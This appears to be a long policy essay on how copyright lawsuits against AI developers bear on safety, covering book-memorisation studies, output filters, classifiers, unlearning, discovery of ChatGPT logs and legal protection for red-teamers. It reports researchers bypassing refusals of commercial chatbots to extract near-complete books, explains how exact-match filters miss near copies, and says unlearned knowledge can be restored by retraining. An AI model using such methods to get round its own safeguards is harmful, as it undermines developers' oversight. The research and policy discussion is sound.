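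*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* applied this test to 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers took 100 tokens from the start of each book, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. Then they moved ten characters along and did it again, about 27,000 times for *The Great Gatsby*. The probability for a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

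p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

A model that gave every correct token a 90 percent chance would reproduce the whole passage only 0.5 percent of the time. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the model had at least a 0.1 percent chance of reproducing it. To check that a passage couldn't reach this threshold by chance, they tested books published after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing in those books came close to the threshold.

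Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. About 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lay within passages it had memorised, and it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book from its first few words. Yet the same test recovered less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. Llama had memorised only about 0.6 percent of random passages from the Books3 collection, but that average does not show how much the result varied between books.

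The researchers ran those models without any filters. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models with their safeguards in place (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book, asked it to continue verbatim and, if it did, kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to find a way round this. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter book.

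| Model | Share of book reproduced | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (refusals bypassed) | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (refusals bypassed) | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank their safeguards, and newer models have since replaced all four. Harry Potter is also an extreme case. The team tried 13 books, most of which it chose because Llama had memorised them, and most attempts recovered no more than 10 percent of the text. None of the models could continue a novel published in July 2025, too late to be in their training data.

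Measurements like these are easy to inflate. Another 2026 study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book after further training. Cooper objects that it counted matches of only five words and pooled them from generated text about a hundred times as long as the book. Its prompts also included detailed plot summaries, which might have given away the book's own phrases. Cooper accepts that some of the longer passages, running to hundreds of words, were genuine. Cooper criticised the study publicly because prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing it in court. Cooper also co-wrote both studies described above, so much of the best evidence comes from one small group of researchers.

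### How a filter against copying works

Developers can reduce copying before training by removing duplicates, because a model is much more likely to memorise a passage that it sees many times. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that when a sequence appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about a thousand times as often as a sequence that appeared once. Katherine Lee and colleagues at Google had found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in the C4 collection of web text. After they removed duplicates, the models they trained produced memorised text about a tenth as often. Both teams published before any author had sued OpenAI, and they were concerned with privacy and model quality. Duplicated passages from famous books are difficult to remove, because reviews, fan sites and study guides quote the books in pieces.

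The next step is refusal training. Trainers collect requests such as "print the full lyrics of this song", pair them with answers that decline and perhaps offer a summary, and adjust the model until it declines similar requests. The model has to recognise requests for copyrighted text, so it may refuse to recite a poem that is out of copyright, or fail to recognise an unusual request for one that is still protected.

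A matching filter checks the answer itself. A simple version works like this:

1. The developer collects the protected texts, removes capitals and punctuation, and cuts each text into overlapping runs of eight words.
2. A program converts every run into a short number and stores the numbers in an index, which is much faster to search than the texts.
3. As the model writes, the program converts each eight-word run of the answer in the same way and looks it up.
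4. If 30 runs in a row match the same work, which means that 37 words in a row match, the program stops the answer or removes the passage.

GitHub's programming assistant Copilot has offered a filter of this kind since 2022. The filter compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub, and can withhold suggestions that match.

An exact filter misses near copies. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model could still output memorised text with small changes when a filter blocked every exact match. A developer can loosen the matching to catch these, but the filter will then block more answers that aren't copied. Building the filter's index may also require the developer to copy the works it is trying to protect. In Bartz, the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that neither side had raised the copies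 Anthropic might have used for its filter, and did not rule on them.

### The legal reward for filtering

Judge Alsup gave considerable weight to Anthropic's filters when he ruled that training was fair use. He compared them to Google's limits on how much of a scanned book its search tool would display. He wrote that the authors "would have a different case" if users had seen infringing text. The filters also affected his view of the market. Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) quotes his finding that training had not put exact copies or "infringing knockoffs" before the public, and so would not displace demand for the authors' books. Ropes & Gray's *From Books to Bots* (2025) advises developers to adopt "robust output filtering and monitoring" for this reason.

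The music publishers' first suit against Anthropic went further and led to a court-enforceable promise about filters. The publishers had asked for an order requiring Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails and barring it from training new models on their lyrics. Judge Eumi Lee strongly recommended that the two sides agree on the guardrails, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"* (2024). They did so on 30 December 2024, and she approved the agreement three days later.

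Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) requires Anthropic to keep its guardrails on current models and apply consistent ones to the text inputs and outputs of new models. Anthropic may change them if the changes do not "materially diminish" their effectiveness. While the case lasts, the publishers can report a failure in writing. Anthropic must then investigate and explain in detail when and how it will fix the problem, or state plainly that it won't. In a statement carried by Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails in Anthropic AI dispute*, Universal presented the deal as an acknowledgement that its claims had merit, although the agreement states that it admits nothing.

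Safety campaigners might want similar terms for filters that block help with weapons. Such terms would stop a developer from quietly weakening those filters in its next model, and would give outsiders a right to a written answer when they found a gap. However, the agreement covers only copying, and it preserved measures that Anthropic had already taken.

The publishers and Anthropic disagree on whether the suit caused those measures. According to PayAuthors, the publishers say in their March 2026 motion that Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued. Anthropic replied that it had long used guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* reports that a few months earlier the publishers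 had themselves cited guardrails from before the suit, as evidence that the company knew users were asking Claude for lyrics. They may have meant different guardrails. On either account, Anthropic strengthened its filters while the publishers were suing it, which makes this the best evidence that a copyright suit changed a safeguard at a frontier developer.

Judge Lee accepted the argument about knowledge in October 2025 and let the publishers pursue claims that Anthropic was responsible for its users' infringement. This could discourage filtering, because installing a filter creates evidence that the company knew about the problem. But the publishers dropped those claims in April 2026, the night before Anthropic filed its brief, so no court has penalised Anthropic for having guardrails.

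People ask chatbots for lyrics. The publishers say that the word "lyric" appeared in more than 170,000 Claude prompts and answers in nine days in 2023 (Complete Music Update, 2025), although some of those users probably wanted new songs. Judge Lee heard argument on the 499 songs in October 2026. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* describes her frustration at getting no clear account of which categories of output were in dispute. A judge has since dismissed the publishers' larger suit, over 20,000 songs, but let them amend their complaint (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

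#### OpenAI's 24 reproductions

Requests for old newspaper articles seem to be much rarer. OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million ChatGPT conversations that a judge ordered it to hand over. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that the newspapers' experts found similar or lower rates. It lists the longest verbatim passages as 29 and 43 words, and only the 43-word passage exceeds the 37-word minimum that researchers use.

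This count depends on what ordinary users happened to ask for and what the safeguards let through, so it is weak evidence of how much the models have memorised. The newspapers' experts tested memorisation separately with more than 250 million prompts, some of them to models that OpenAI has never released. OpenAI says the experts obtained parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles, and on average less than 4.4 percent of the text of each. But the Times alone is suing over about six million articles, and 2.6 percent of those would be about 157,000.

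The publishers object mainly to training, and outputs are one of five stages of copying on which they want a ruling. PPC Land reports that they are not yet seeking judgment against OpenAI on outputs because the court must first decide a motion for sanctions. OpenAI's filters could still help it argue that training was fair use, as Anthropic's did.

### Filters against weapons and cyberattacks

Anthropic's main filter against help with weapons, which the company calls Constitutional Classifiers, uses separately trained models to judge requests and answers instead of looking them up in an index. Its researchers wrote rules describing which kinds of content to allow and forbid, used a model to generate many example conversations from the rules, and trained the classifiers on those examples. In tests that Anthropic published in early 2025, attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help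 succeeded 86 percent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 percent of the time with them. With the classifiers, the model also refused slightly more harmless requests and took about 24 percent more computing power to run.

Copyright and safety filters run at the same point, so a company can use the same system for both, checking an answer as it appears, stopping it partway if needed, logging the event and counting false alarms. Ahmed and colleagues describe the safeguards they tested as part of the same layers of refusals and filters that block other misuse. They reported their results to the companies 90 days before publishing, as security researchers do with software flaws. A developer that strengthened its refusals in response might have made other forbidden answers harder to obtain. However, the team had used a published technique against those refusals, so the developers probably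 learned little new about the refusals' weaknesses.

An expert on a company's models can end up working on both copyright and safety. In 2024 Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan gave sworn evidence in the dispute over lyric guardrails (Kaplan (2024), in *Declaration of Jared Kaplan*), though preparing a declaration takes little time. That October Anthropic put him in charge of carrying out its policy on catastrophic risks.

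Developers seem mostly to have adapted safety methods for copyright, rather than the reverse. Anthropic published work on training an assistant to refuse harmful requests in April 2022, 18 months before the music publishers sued. Developers could then extend refusals to requests for lyrics with fairly little extra work.

A filter that looks for matching text is less useful for safety than for copyright because it misses paraphrases. A model that explains a novel's plot in its own words usually doesn't infringe, since copyright protects the author's expression and not the underlying ideas and facts. But a paraphrase of instructions for making a nerve agent is as dangerous as the original document. A program can check for copied lyrics without understanding them, while a weapons classifier has to judge what an answer would enable someone to do. That can be hard to tell, since the same facts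 about a toxin might help a nurse treat a patient or a poisoner choose a dose.

The two filters also have to stop different kinds of users. *Extracting memorized pieces* argues that the case against a developer is strong if simple prompts produce copies, and weaker if a user has to try hundreds or thousands of times. Anthropic also argues that whoever prompts Claude for lyrics is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed outputs. A developer may therefore satisfy a court with a filter that stops casual requests. A weapons filter has to stop the few people willing to try thousands of times, and 24 failures in 20 million conversations could be far too many.

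### Whether unlearning has helped

Machine unlearning, if it worked, would let a developer remove a novel or a body of weapons knowledge from a model without training a new one. Privacy law prompted much of the early research, but copyright inspired one of the best-known experiments on a language model. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft tried to make a small Llama model forget the Harry Potter books. Their method took about one hour on a graphics processor, compared with 184,000 for the original training. Afterward, the model no longer seemed able to identify Harry. Aengus Lynch and colleagues retested it in 2024 and found that it answered questions about the books roughly as well as the original model.

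Safety researchers took up unlearning too. The WMDP project of 2024 wrote more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Its unlearning method disrupts a model's internal handling of those subjects. One model's score on the biology questions fell from about 64 percent to 31 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell by only about one point. The team also tried an earlier method, whose inventors had tested it on both copyrighted text and harmful answers. That method removed much less of the dangerous knowledge and did far more damage to the model's general knowledge.

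Even the better technique mostly hid the knowledge. Jakub Łucki and colleagues found that a little further training on unrelated material brought most of it back. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several unlearning methods and recovered 88 percent of the original accuracy by retraining models on other facts. *Deep Ignorance* reports more lasting results from filtering text before training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), which Cooper also led, points out that in both copyright and safety, removing a source doesn't guarantee that the unwanted answers will stop, because a model can work them out or recombine them from the material that remains.

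In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic published a more promising method. During training, it directs what a model learns about a chosen subject into one part of the weights, which engineers can then delete. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after the WMDP method. The researchers tested it on small models, and their aim from the start was to remove dangerous knowledge. Copyright helped draw attention to unlearning, but the techniques that matter most to safety came from safety research.

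### Content ID as a precedent

YouTube's Content ID is the best-known copyright filter whose methods were later applied to other harms. Copyright owners supply reference recordings, and the system reduces each one to a digital fingerprint and compares it with every upload. An owner can block a matching video, track it or take its advertising revenue. YouTube introduced the system in October 2007, seven months after the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion. The lawsuit was not the only reason, because YouTube had already agreed, in a September 2006 licensing deal with Warner Music, to provide a system for identifying recordings.

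Nine years later, Reuters reported that YouTube and Facebook had begun to use automatic matching, a technology developed for copyright enforcement, against Islamic State videos. In December 2016, YouTube, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter agreed to share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. Copyright enforcement wasn't the only source of such tools. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid had developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse.

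In each case the platforms looked for new copies of files that someone had already identified. After a gunman broadcast his attack on mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, blocking 1.2 million of them during upload. Matching could not catch the original broadcast because there was no earlier copy to match it against. To find extremist videos that nobody had seen before, YouTube trained separate classifiers on videos its reviewers had judged, much as Anthropic later trained classifiers on example conversations.

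The precedent therefore suggests that if biologists listed hazardous documents or genetic sequences that no model should print, a developer could add them to the index it already uses for song lyrics. The filter would block the listed text but miss a new explanation of the same method.

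## What discovery brought into the open and what developers now keep quiet

OpenAI's count of 24 copied passages came from conversations that it had fought for months to withhold. In discovery, a court can force a developer to open its data to the other side's experts, who might find something that matters for safety. Fear of discovery could also lead developers to publish less about their models.

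### The fight over ChatGPT's conversations

ChatGPT's output logs record what users typed and what the model answered. The newspapers wanted them as evidence of copying, but OpenAI deletes some of them, often because users ask it to. In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge managing discovery for Judge Stein, refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether it could set the deleted chats apart or anonymise them, and its answers did not satisfy her. On 13 May, she ordered the company to preserve all the logs it would otherwise delete, even when a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

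The next day OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, citing its "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments" to hundreds of millions of people. Wang ended the general duty to preserve chats on 9 October 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, notes that OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved and data from accounts that the Times had flagged. For five months the lawsuit had weakened user protection, because OpenAI was storing chats that people believed they had deleted. OpenAI said that a small legal and security team controlled access to them. The order took some time from safety work if those security staff also guard OpenAI's models against theft, but OpenAI has not said whether they do.

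The two sides also disagreed about how many conversations the newspapers could read. OpenAI compresses old logs, so it would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every mention of the New York Times. Both sides agreed to use a sample instead. The newspapers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then 120 million, and eventually accepted 20 million.

OpenAI used software to remove names, contact details and identifying numbers from the sample. In its formal objection that December, OpenAI (2025) argued that the chats would still be private, because a user who describes an immigration problem or a trading strategy reveals something sensitive even without a name. The company offered to search for text from the newspapers' articles and hand over only the relevant chats. The newspapers themselves estimated that these made up 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations, or 200 to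 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI also complained that Wang had protected the same kind of information in the Times's own ChatGPT logs. In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said that courts don't let people who sue Google search the emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

Wang replied that even chats without copied text were relevant, because OpenAI's defence relies partly on the other things people do with ChatGPT. Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*, a summary by the law firm Pearl Cohen, reports that he thought users had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose phone calls were secretly recorded, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He also relied on the smaller sample, the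 removal of identifying details and a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material in a lawsuit. These reasons don't fully answer OpenAI's objection, since a person who confides in ChatGPT hasn't agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read the conversation.

OpenAI had already delivered the sample in December, with more than 19 billion redactions. Wang noted that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January.

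On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the collections as recently discovered. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the conversations predate OpenAI's filter against copied text, and that the company also had to hand over parts of the journal of its president, Greg Brockman. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes Wang's finding that OpenAI had not properly prepared its witness, Vincent Monaco, for his deposition.

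In July the newspapers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI told the court it had no efficient way to search its training data or logs when it had already searched both, partly in an effort called Project Giraffe. They also allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after Wang's preservation order. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. It had earlier argued that the 78 million chats came from the same pool as the sample, not a new source. Outsiders can't tell who is right because much of the newspapers' evidence is blacked out. The court had not ruled when both sides sought summary judgment in September.

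### What outsiders learned about safety

The protective order keeps most of this material from the public, and the parties black out confidential passages in their filings. The newspapers' experts had to inspect the training data in a single room in San Francisco, on laptops that OpenAI provided. In September 2026, Bloomberg's legal publisher asked the court to unseal the Times's proposed new complaint. The newspapers didn't object, but Microsoft did, according to PayAuthors' *Bloomberg Industry Group asks to intervene in the New York Times case* (2026).

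The documents made public are mostly about business. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a message in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called AI products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. The message may help the Times show market harm, but it contains no information about dangerous models.

The public record of the New York case has so far produced no known result of a test for dangerous capabilities, no safety budget and no account of how OpenAI protects its models from theft. Three details have some bearing on safety work:

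- If the newspapers are right about Project Giraffe, OpenAI can search very large collections of text and chats for particular content. Its safety staff could use such tools to look for weapons instructions in training data or for users who ask about them.
- OpenAI says it used a blocklist to keep the publishers' websites out of its training data, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). It could exclude hazardous websites in the same way.
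- Monaco estimated that anonymising the 20 million chats would take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of the time on it. That is three or four days of work.

Monaco's estimate is rare direct evidence on whether lawsuits take engineers away from other work, and it suggests a very small burden. The newspapers accuse him of exaggerating how hard such tasks were, so the true figure may be even lower. But the estimate covers only one step. OpenAI blacked out its estimates for building a search system, and its staff also had to set up the inspection room and handle dozens of emails and calls about it.

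The authors' case against Meta produced a more direct disclosure. In January 2025 The Verge reported on an internal email about using Library Genesis to train a Llama model. The conditions it listed for going ahead included removing files clearly marked as pirated, not citing the library publicly as a source, and testing the models for help with biological, chemical, nuclear and explosive weapons. So at least one frontier developer considered copyright and severe harm in the same decision about training data. The email doesn't show that Meta ran the tests, or that it would have skipped them if it had bought the books.

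Judges allow discovery only on matters relevant to the claims, which limits what a copyright case can reveal. A copyright plaintiff who asked for the results of a pathogen test, for example, would have to explain how they relate to copying. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, over the company's departure from its charitable mission, revealed more about how OpenAI's leaders behave. Brockman's journal first came to light in that case, and co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified about a memo in which he had accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of lying.

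### Court inspection as a model for safety audits

Developers now choose which safety auditors to admit and negotiate what those auditors may publish. A court can require a company to open its data and its staff to testify under oath, and can penalise the company for withholding evidence. The New York case shows that outsiders can inspect training data without taking a copy away. A regulator with similar powers could let biologists search a training set in a locked room for hazardous documents, without anyone having to publish the documents or the developer's methods.

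Sampling would work less well for safety than for copyright. The newspapers want to know how often ChatGPT copies articles, and a random sample of 20 million chats can give a good estimate. A safety auditor may be looking for a handful of dangerous conversations. If such conversations make up a share p of all chats, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a fraction p of chats are dangerous, a random sample of n chats has a 5 percent chance of containing none of them when np is about 3. An auditor who found no dangerous chats in a random sample of 20 million could therefore be 95 percent confident only that the rate was below about 1 in 6.7 million. If the developer had stored 10 billion chats, up to 1,500 of them could still be dangerous.

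Deletion makes the problem worse. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chats they had chosen because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Losing a random 5 percent of chats would hardly affect an estimate of copying. But someone who asks for help with a weapon has a strong reason to delete the conversation, so the missing chats could be the ones an auditor most needs. Redaction software could also hide evidence if it removes too many numbers, such as the quantities in a recipe for a toxin.

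A better method could build on OpenAI's own privacy proposal, in which the company offered to search for relevant chats and analyse the rest with classifiers, without showing anyone their contents. A safety auditor could supply a classifier, have the developer run it on every conversation, and read only the flagged ones. This would protect most users' privacy and cover far more conversations than a sample. But the auditor would have to trust the developer to run the classifier on everything, and the newspapers' central complaint is that OpenAI misled them about what it could search. The auditor would need an independent check, such as planting test conversations to see whether the classifier flags them.

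Court inspection is also slow and expensive. The newspapers asked for logs in May 2024 and didn't get a usable sample until January 2026, by which time OpenAI had released several newer models. They count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings over evidence they say OpenAI withheld. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports from the Times's financial filings that the newspaper had spent more than $28 million on its AI cases by July 2026, including one against the search company Perplexity. An audit before a model's release would have to finish within weeks, so lawmakers would need to settle the rules of access in advance.

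Protective orders generally restrict the use of confidential material to the case, so an expert who found a dangerous flaw while looking for copied articles might not be free to warn anyone outside the case. A safety audit would instead need to require auditors to report serious findings to a regulator.

### Whether lawsuits made developers more secretive

The email that The Verge described is good evidence that legal and political risk made Meta hide a source. It warned that press coverage of pirated training data could weaken the company's position with regulators. Meta had been more open in February 2023, when its paper on the first Llama model listed Books3 among the training data. Book authors cited that disclosure when they sued Meta in July. Less than two weeks later, the Llama 2 paper said only that the data came from publicly available sources. Meta had probably drafted that paper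 before the complaint, although its lawyers could already have seen the risk of naming its sources.

In June 2025 Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit EleutherAI, wrote that copyright suits had "drastically decreased the transparency companies engage in" without much changing where they got their data. She said researchers at some companies had named lawsuits as the reason they couldn't release work on training data. She didn't identify the researchers, and EleutherAI publishes its own datasets and has an interest in openness. Still, her account is testimony that the lawsuits caused companies to disclose less, while a comparison of dates could show only that disclosure fell after the suits began.

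Fear of liability can affect what a company discloses long before anyone sues. In 2020 OpenAI publicly described two of GPT-3's datasets as Books1 and Books2. Class Plaintiffs' *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) alleges that staff knew them as LibGen1 and LibGen2. If that is right, the company was already hiding a pirate source. OpenAI deleted both datasets in 2022, a year before the first copyright suits against it over books, and gave "non-use" as the reason, according to LegalReader. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Wang ruled that the company could not keep confidential its lawyers' communications about why it deleted them (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v OpenAI again* (2025)), and OpenAI (2025) filed an objection with Judge Stein.

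Competition explains much of the remaining secrecy. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, the computing power used to train it and how its dataset was built, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that "training data is technology". He did not reply when the reporter asked whether OpenAI could say for certain that its data contained no pirated material. OpenAI may have been concerned about both competition and legal risk, and a company would rather admit to the first.

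The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, offers a partial test of whether copyright suits have made developers more secretive. It scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, though part of the fall may come from new criteria and newly added companies. In the 2025 edition, developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Fear of copyright suits could explain the secrecy about data, but revealing how many chips a developer used would give authors no useful evidence, and competition could explain the secrecy about both data and computing power.

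Anthropic's dealings with METR also show that a developer can have reasons for secrecy unrelated to copyright. In METR's November 2026 assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because faster rivals would leave everyone less time to prepare. But the redactions also kept information about severe risk from outsiders, which withholding a list of pirated books would not have done.

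The lawsuits have probably made developers quieter about particular sources of training data, especially pirated ones, and have made it harder for some of their researchers to publish work on data. That can hurt safety research on how training text affects a model's behaviour. There is much less reason to think the lawsuits caused the wider secrecy about computing power, training methods and test results.

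### Laws that require disclosure

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. They must describe the sources, the approximate amount of data and how they cleaned it. They must also state whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, whether they bought or licensed any of it, and whether they used synthetic data. The law requires only a high-level summary and sets no penalty of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded in general terms, so an author could not use their summaries to check for a particular novel, nor could a biologist check for a particular protocol.

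Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect, arguing that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described the threat to its secrets only in general and hypothetical terms. xAI's complaint relies on the data's value to competitors, which supports the commercial explanation for secrecy, although a developer that feared copyright suits would have little reason to say so in court.

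The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template for the summary, large companies list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. One stated purpose of the summary is to help copyright owners enforce their rights. Safety researchers could also use the list to check whether a model was trained on a forum known for weapons advice, but not which of the forum's pages were used.

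Laws that require developers to name their sources could weaken the link between lawsuits and secrecy, because developers could no longer avoid suits by staying silent. But these laws also give developers more reason to answer vaguely, since every detail may become evidence.

### Legal risks for outside testers

The Times's complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing articles almost word for word. OpenAI at first called this a "rare bug" (Fortune, 2024). In February 2024 it told the court that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products", needed tens of thousands of attempts and used deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The dispute continued into March 2026, when OpenAI asked for the prompts behind the examples and for permission to depose the consultant who had worked on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in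 AI Lawsuit* (2026).

Safety researchers use much the same methods as the Times's consultant. To find out whether a model will help with a weapon, they send it thousands of prompts, disguise their purpose and look for ways around its refusals. If a court accepted OpenAI's argument that this is hacking, researchers would run a legal risk whenever they tested a model without permission. OpenAI made the argument to discredit evidence against it in a lawsuit, not against a safety researcher, but a company could use it to silence an unwelcome tester.

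The artist Reid Southen got the image generator Midjourney to produce close copies of film stills and posted the results. Midjourney then banned him, along with two more accounts he opened to continue the tests. He described this in a January 2024 article with the psychologist Gary Marcus. Midjourney isn't a frontier developer, but its reaction shows how a company worried about infringement can end up blocking research into its model's faults.

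Another risk comes from Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which prohibits people from breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. A researcher who bypasses a model's safeguards might violate it, even without copying anything. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and researchers asked for one to cover testing generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Justice Department supported protection for such research.

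The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption from section 1201 in October 2024, on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The office took the researchers' concerns seriously but found that most of their problems came from account bans and terms of service, which an exemption would not change. If the office is right, the refusal harmed testers less than it might seem, because an exemption would not have restored Southen's account. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027.

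Shayne Longpre and colleagues had proposed a remedy for both problems in March 2024. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, they asked developers to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers test models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support. The paper reports that OpenAI, after reading a draft, extended its existing protection for security researchers to some safety research. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding software flaws, published a standard promise that companies can adopt for AI research.

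These protections are voluntary, and each company decides what counts as good faith. A promise not to sue also doesn't prevent a third party, such as a music publisher, from demanding a tester's records in a lawsuit. Ahmed and colleagues published the tests in which they bypassed two models' refusals despite this risk.

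## Copyright in the politics of AI regulation

Legislators could require much of the openness that developers resist in court, and could give outside testers the legal protection they lack. But the ministers and officials who would write such laws often handle copyright too. A long copyright dispute could displace safety legislation, much as a lawsuit might displace a company's safety tests. It could also bring safety campaigners famous allies, since actors and musicians have their own grievances against the same companies. Or legislators might handle the two subjects separately, with little effect on each other.

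### The postponed British bill

The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Ministers first planned a narrow bill. According to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*, it would have required companies to submit large language models to the government's AI Safety Institute for testing, and it was due before Christmas 2024.

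Ministers delayed the UK's AI bill twice. Early in 2025, three Labour sources said it would not appear before the summer. City AM attributes the delay to the new US administration's dislike of regulation and to ministers' fear of deterring investment, particularly by American technology companies. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), a law firm's analysis, connects the delay to Britain's refusal to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance criticised "excessive" regulation.

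In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI developers train on published works unless the owners opted out, and many British artists were furious. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, took up their cause with an amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a mostly technical measure. Her amendment would have led to rules requiring developers to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. Peers backed versions of it four times in under a month, and the House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, rejected each one.

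| Lords vote, 2025 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | 272 | 125 |
| 19 May | 287 | 118 |
| 2 June | 242 | 116 |
| 4 June | 221 | 116 |

During these votes, ministers argued that copyright needed a separate, fuller law. On 7 June the Guardian reported that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was planning a "comprehensive" AI bill covering both safety and copyright, which would not be ready before the next session of Parliament. *AI View* (2025), a bulletin from another law firm, Simmons & Simmons, also reported that month that plans for a more comprehensive bill were likely to delay AI regulation. The data bill became law on 19 June without the disclosure rule, but it required ministers to report on copyright within nine months.

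The second delay is good evidence that copyright displaced safety legislation, at least for a while. Kyle's department handled both subjects, and ministers chose to tie a short bill about testing a few models to one of the most bitter arguments in British politics. But they had already postponed the narrow bill for other reasons, which still applied in June. A minister reluctant to annoy Washington may also have found a wider bill a convenient reason to wait.

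The safety bill did not move faster once Parliament stopped voting on Kidron's amendment, which suggests that copyright was not the main obstacle. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found the government still struggling in October 2026 to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, none of which concerns copyright. They include the lack of any legal power to get access to models or to stop a dangerous one.

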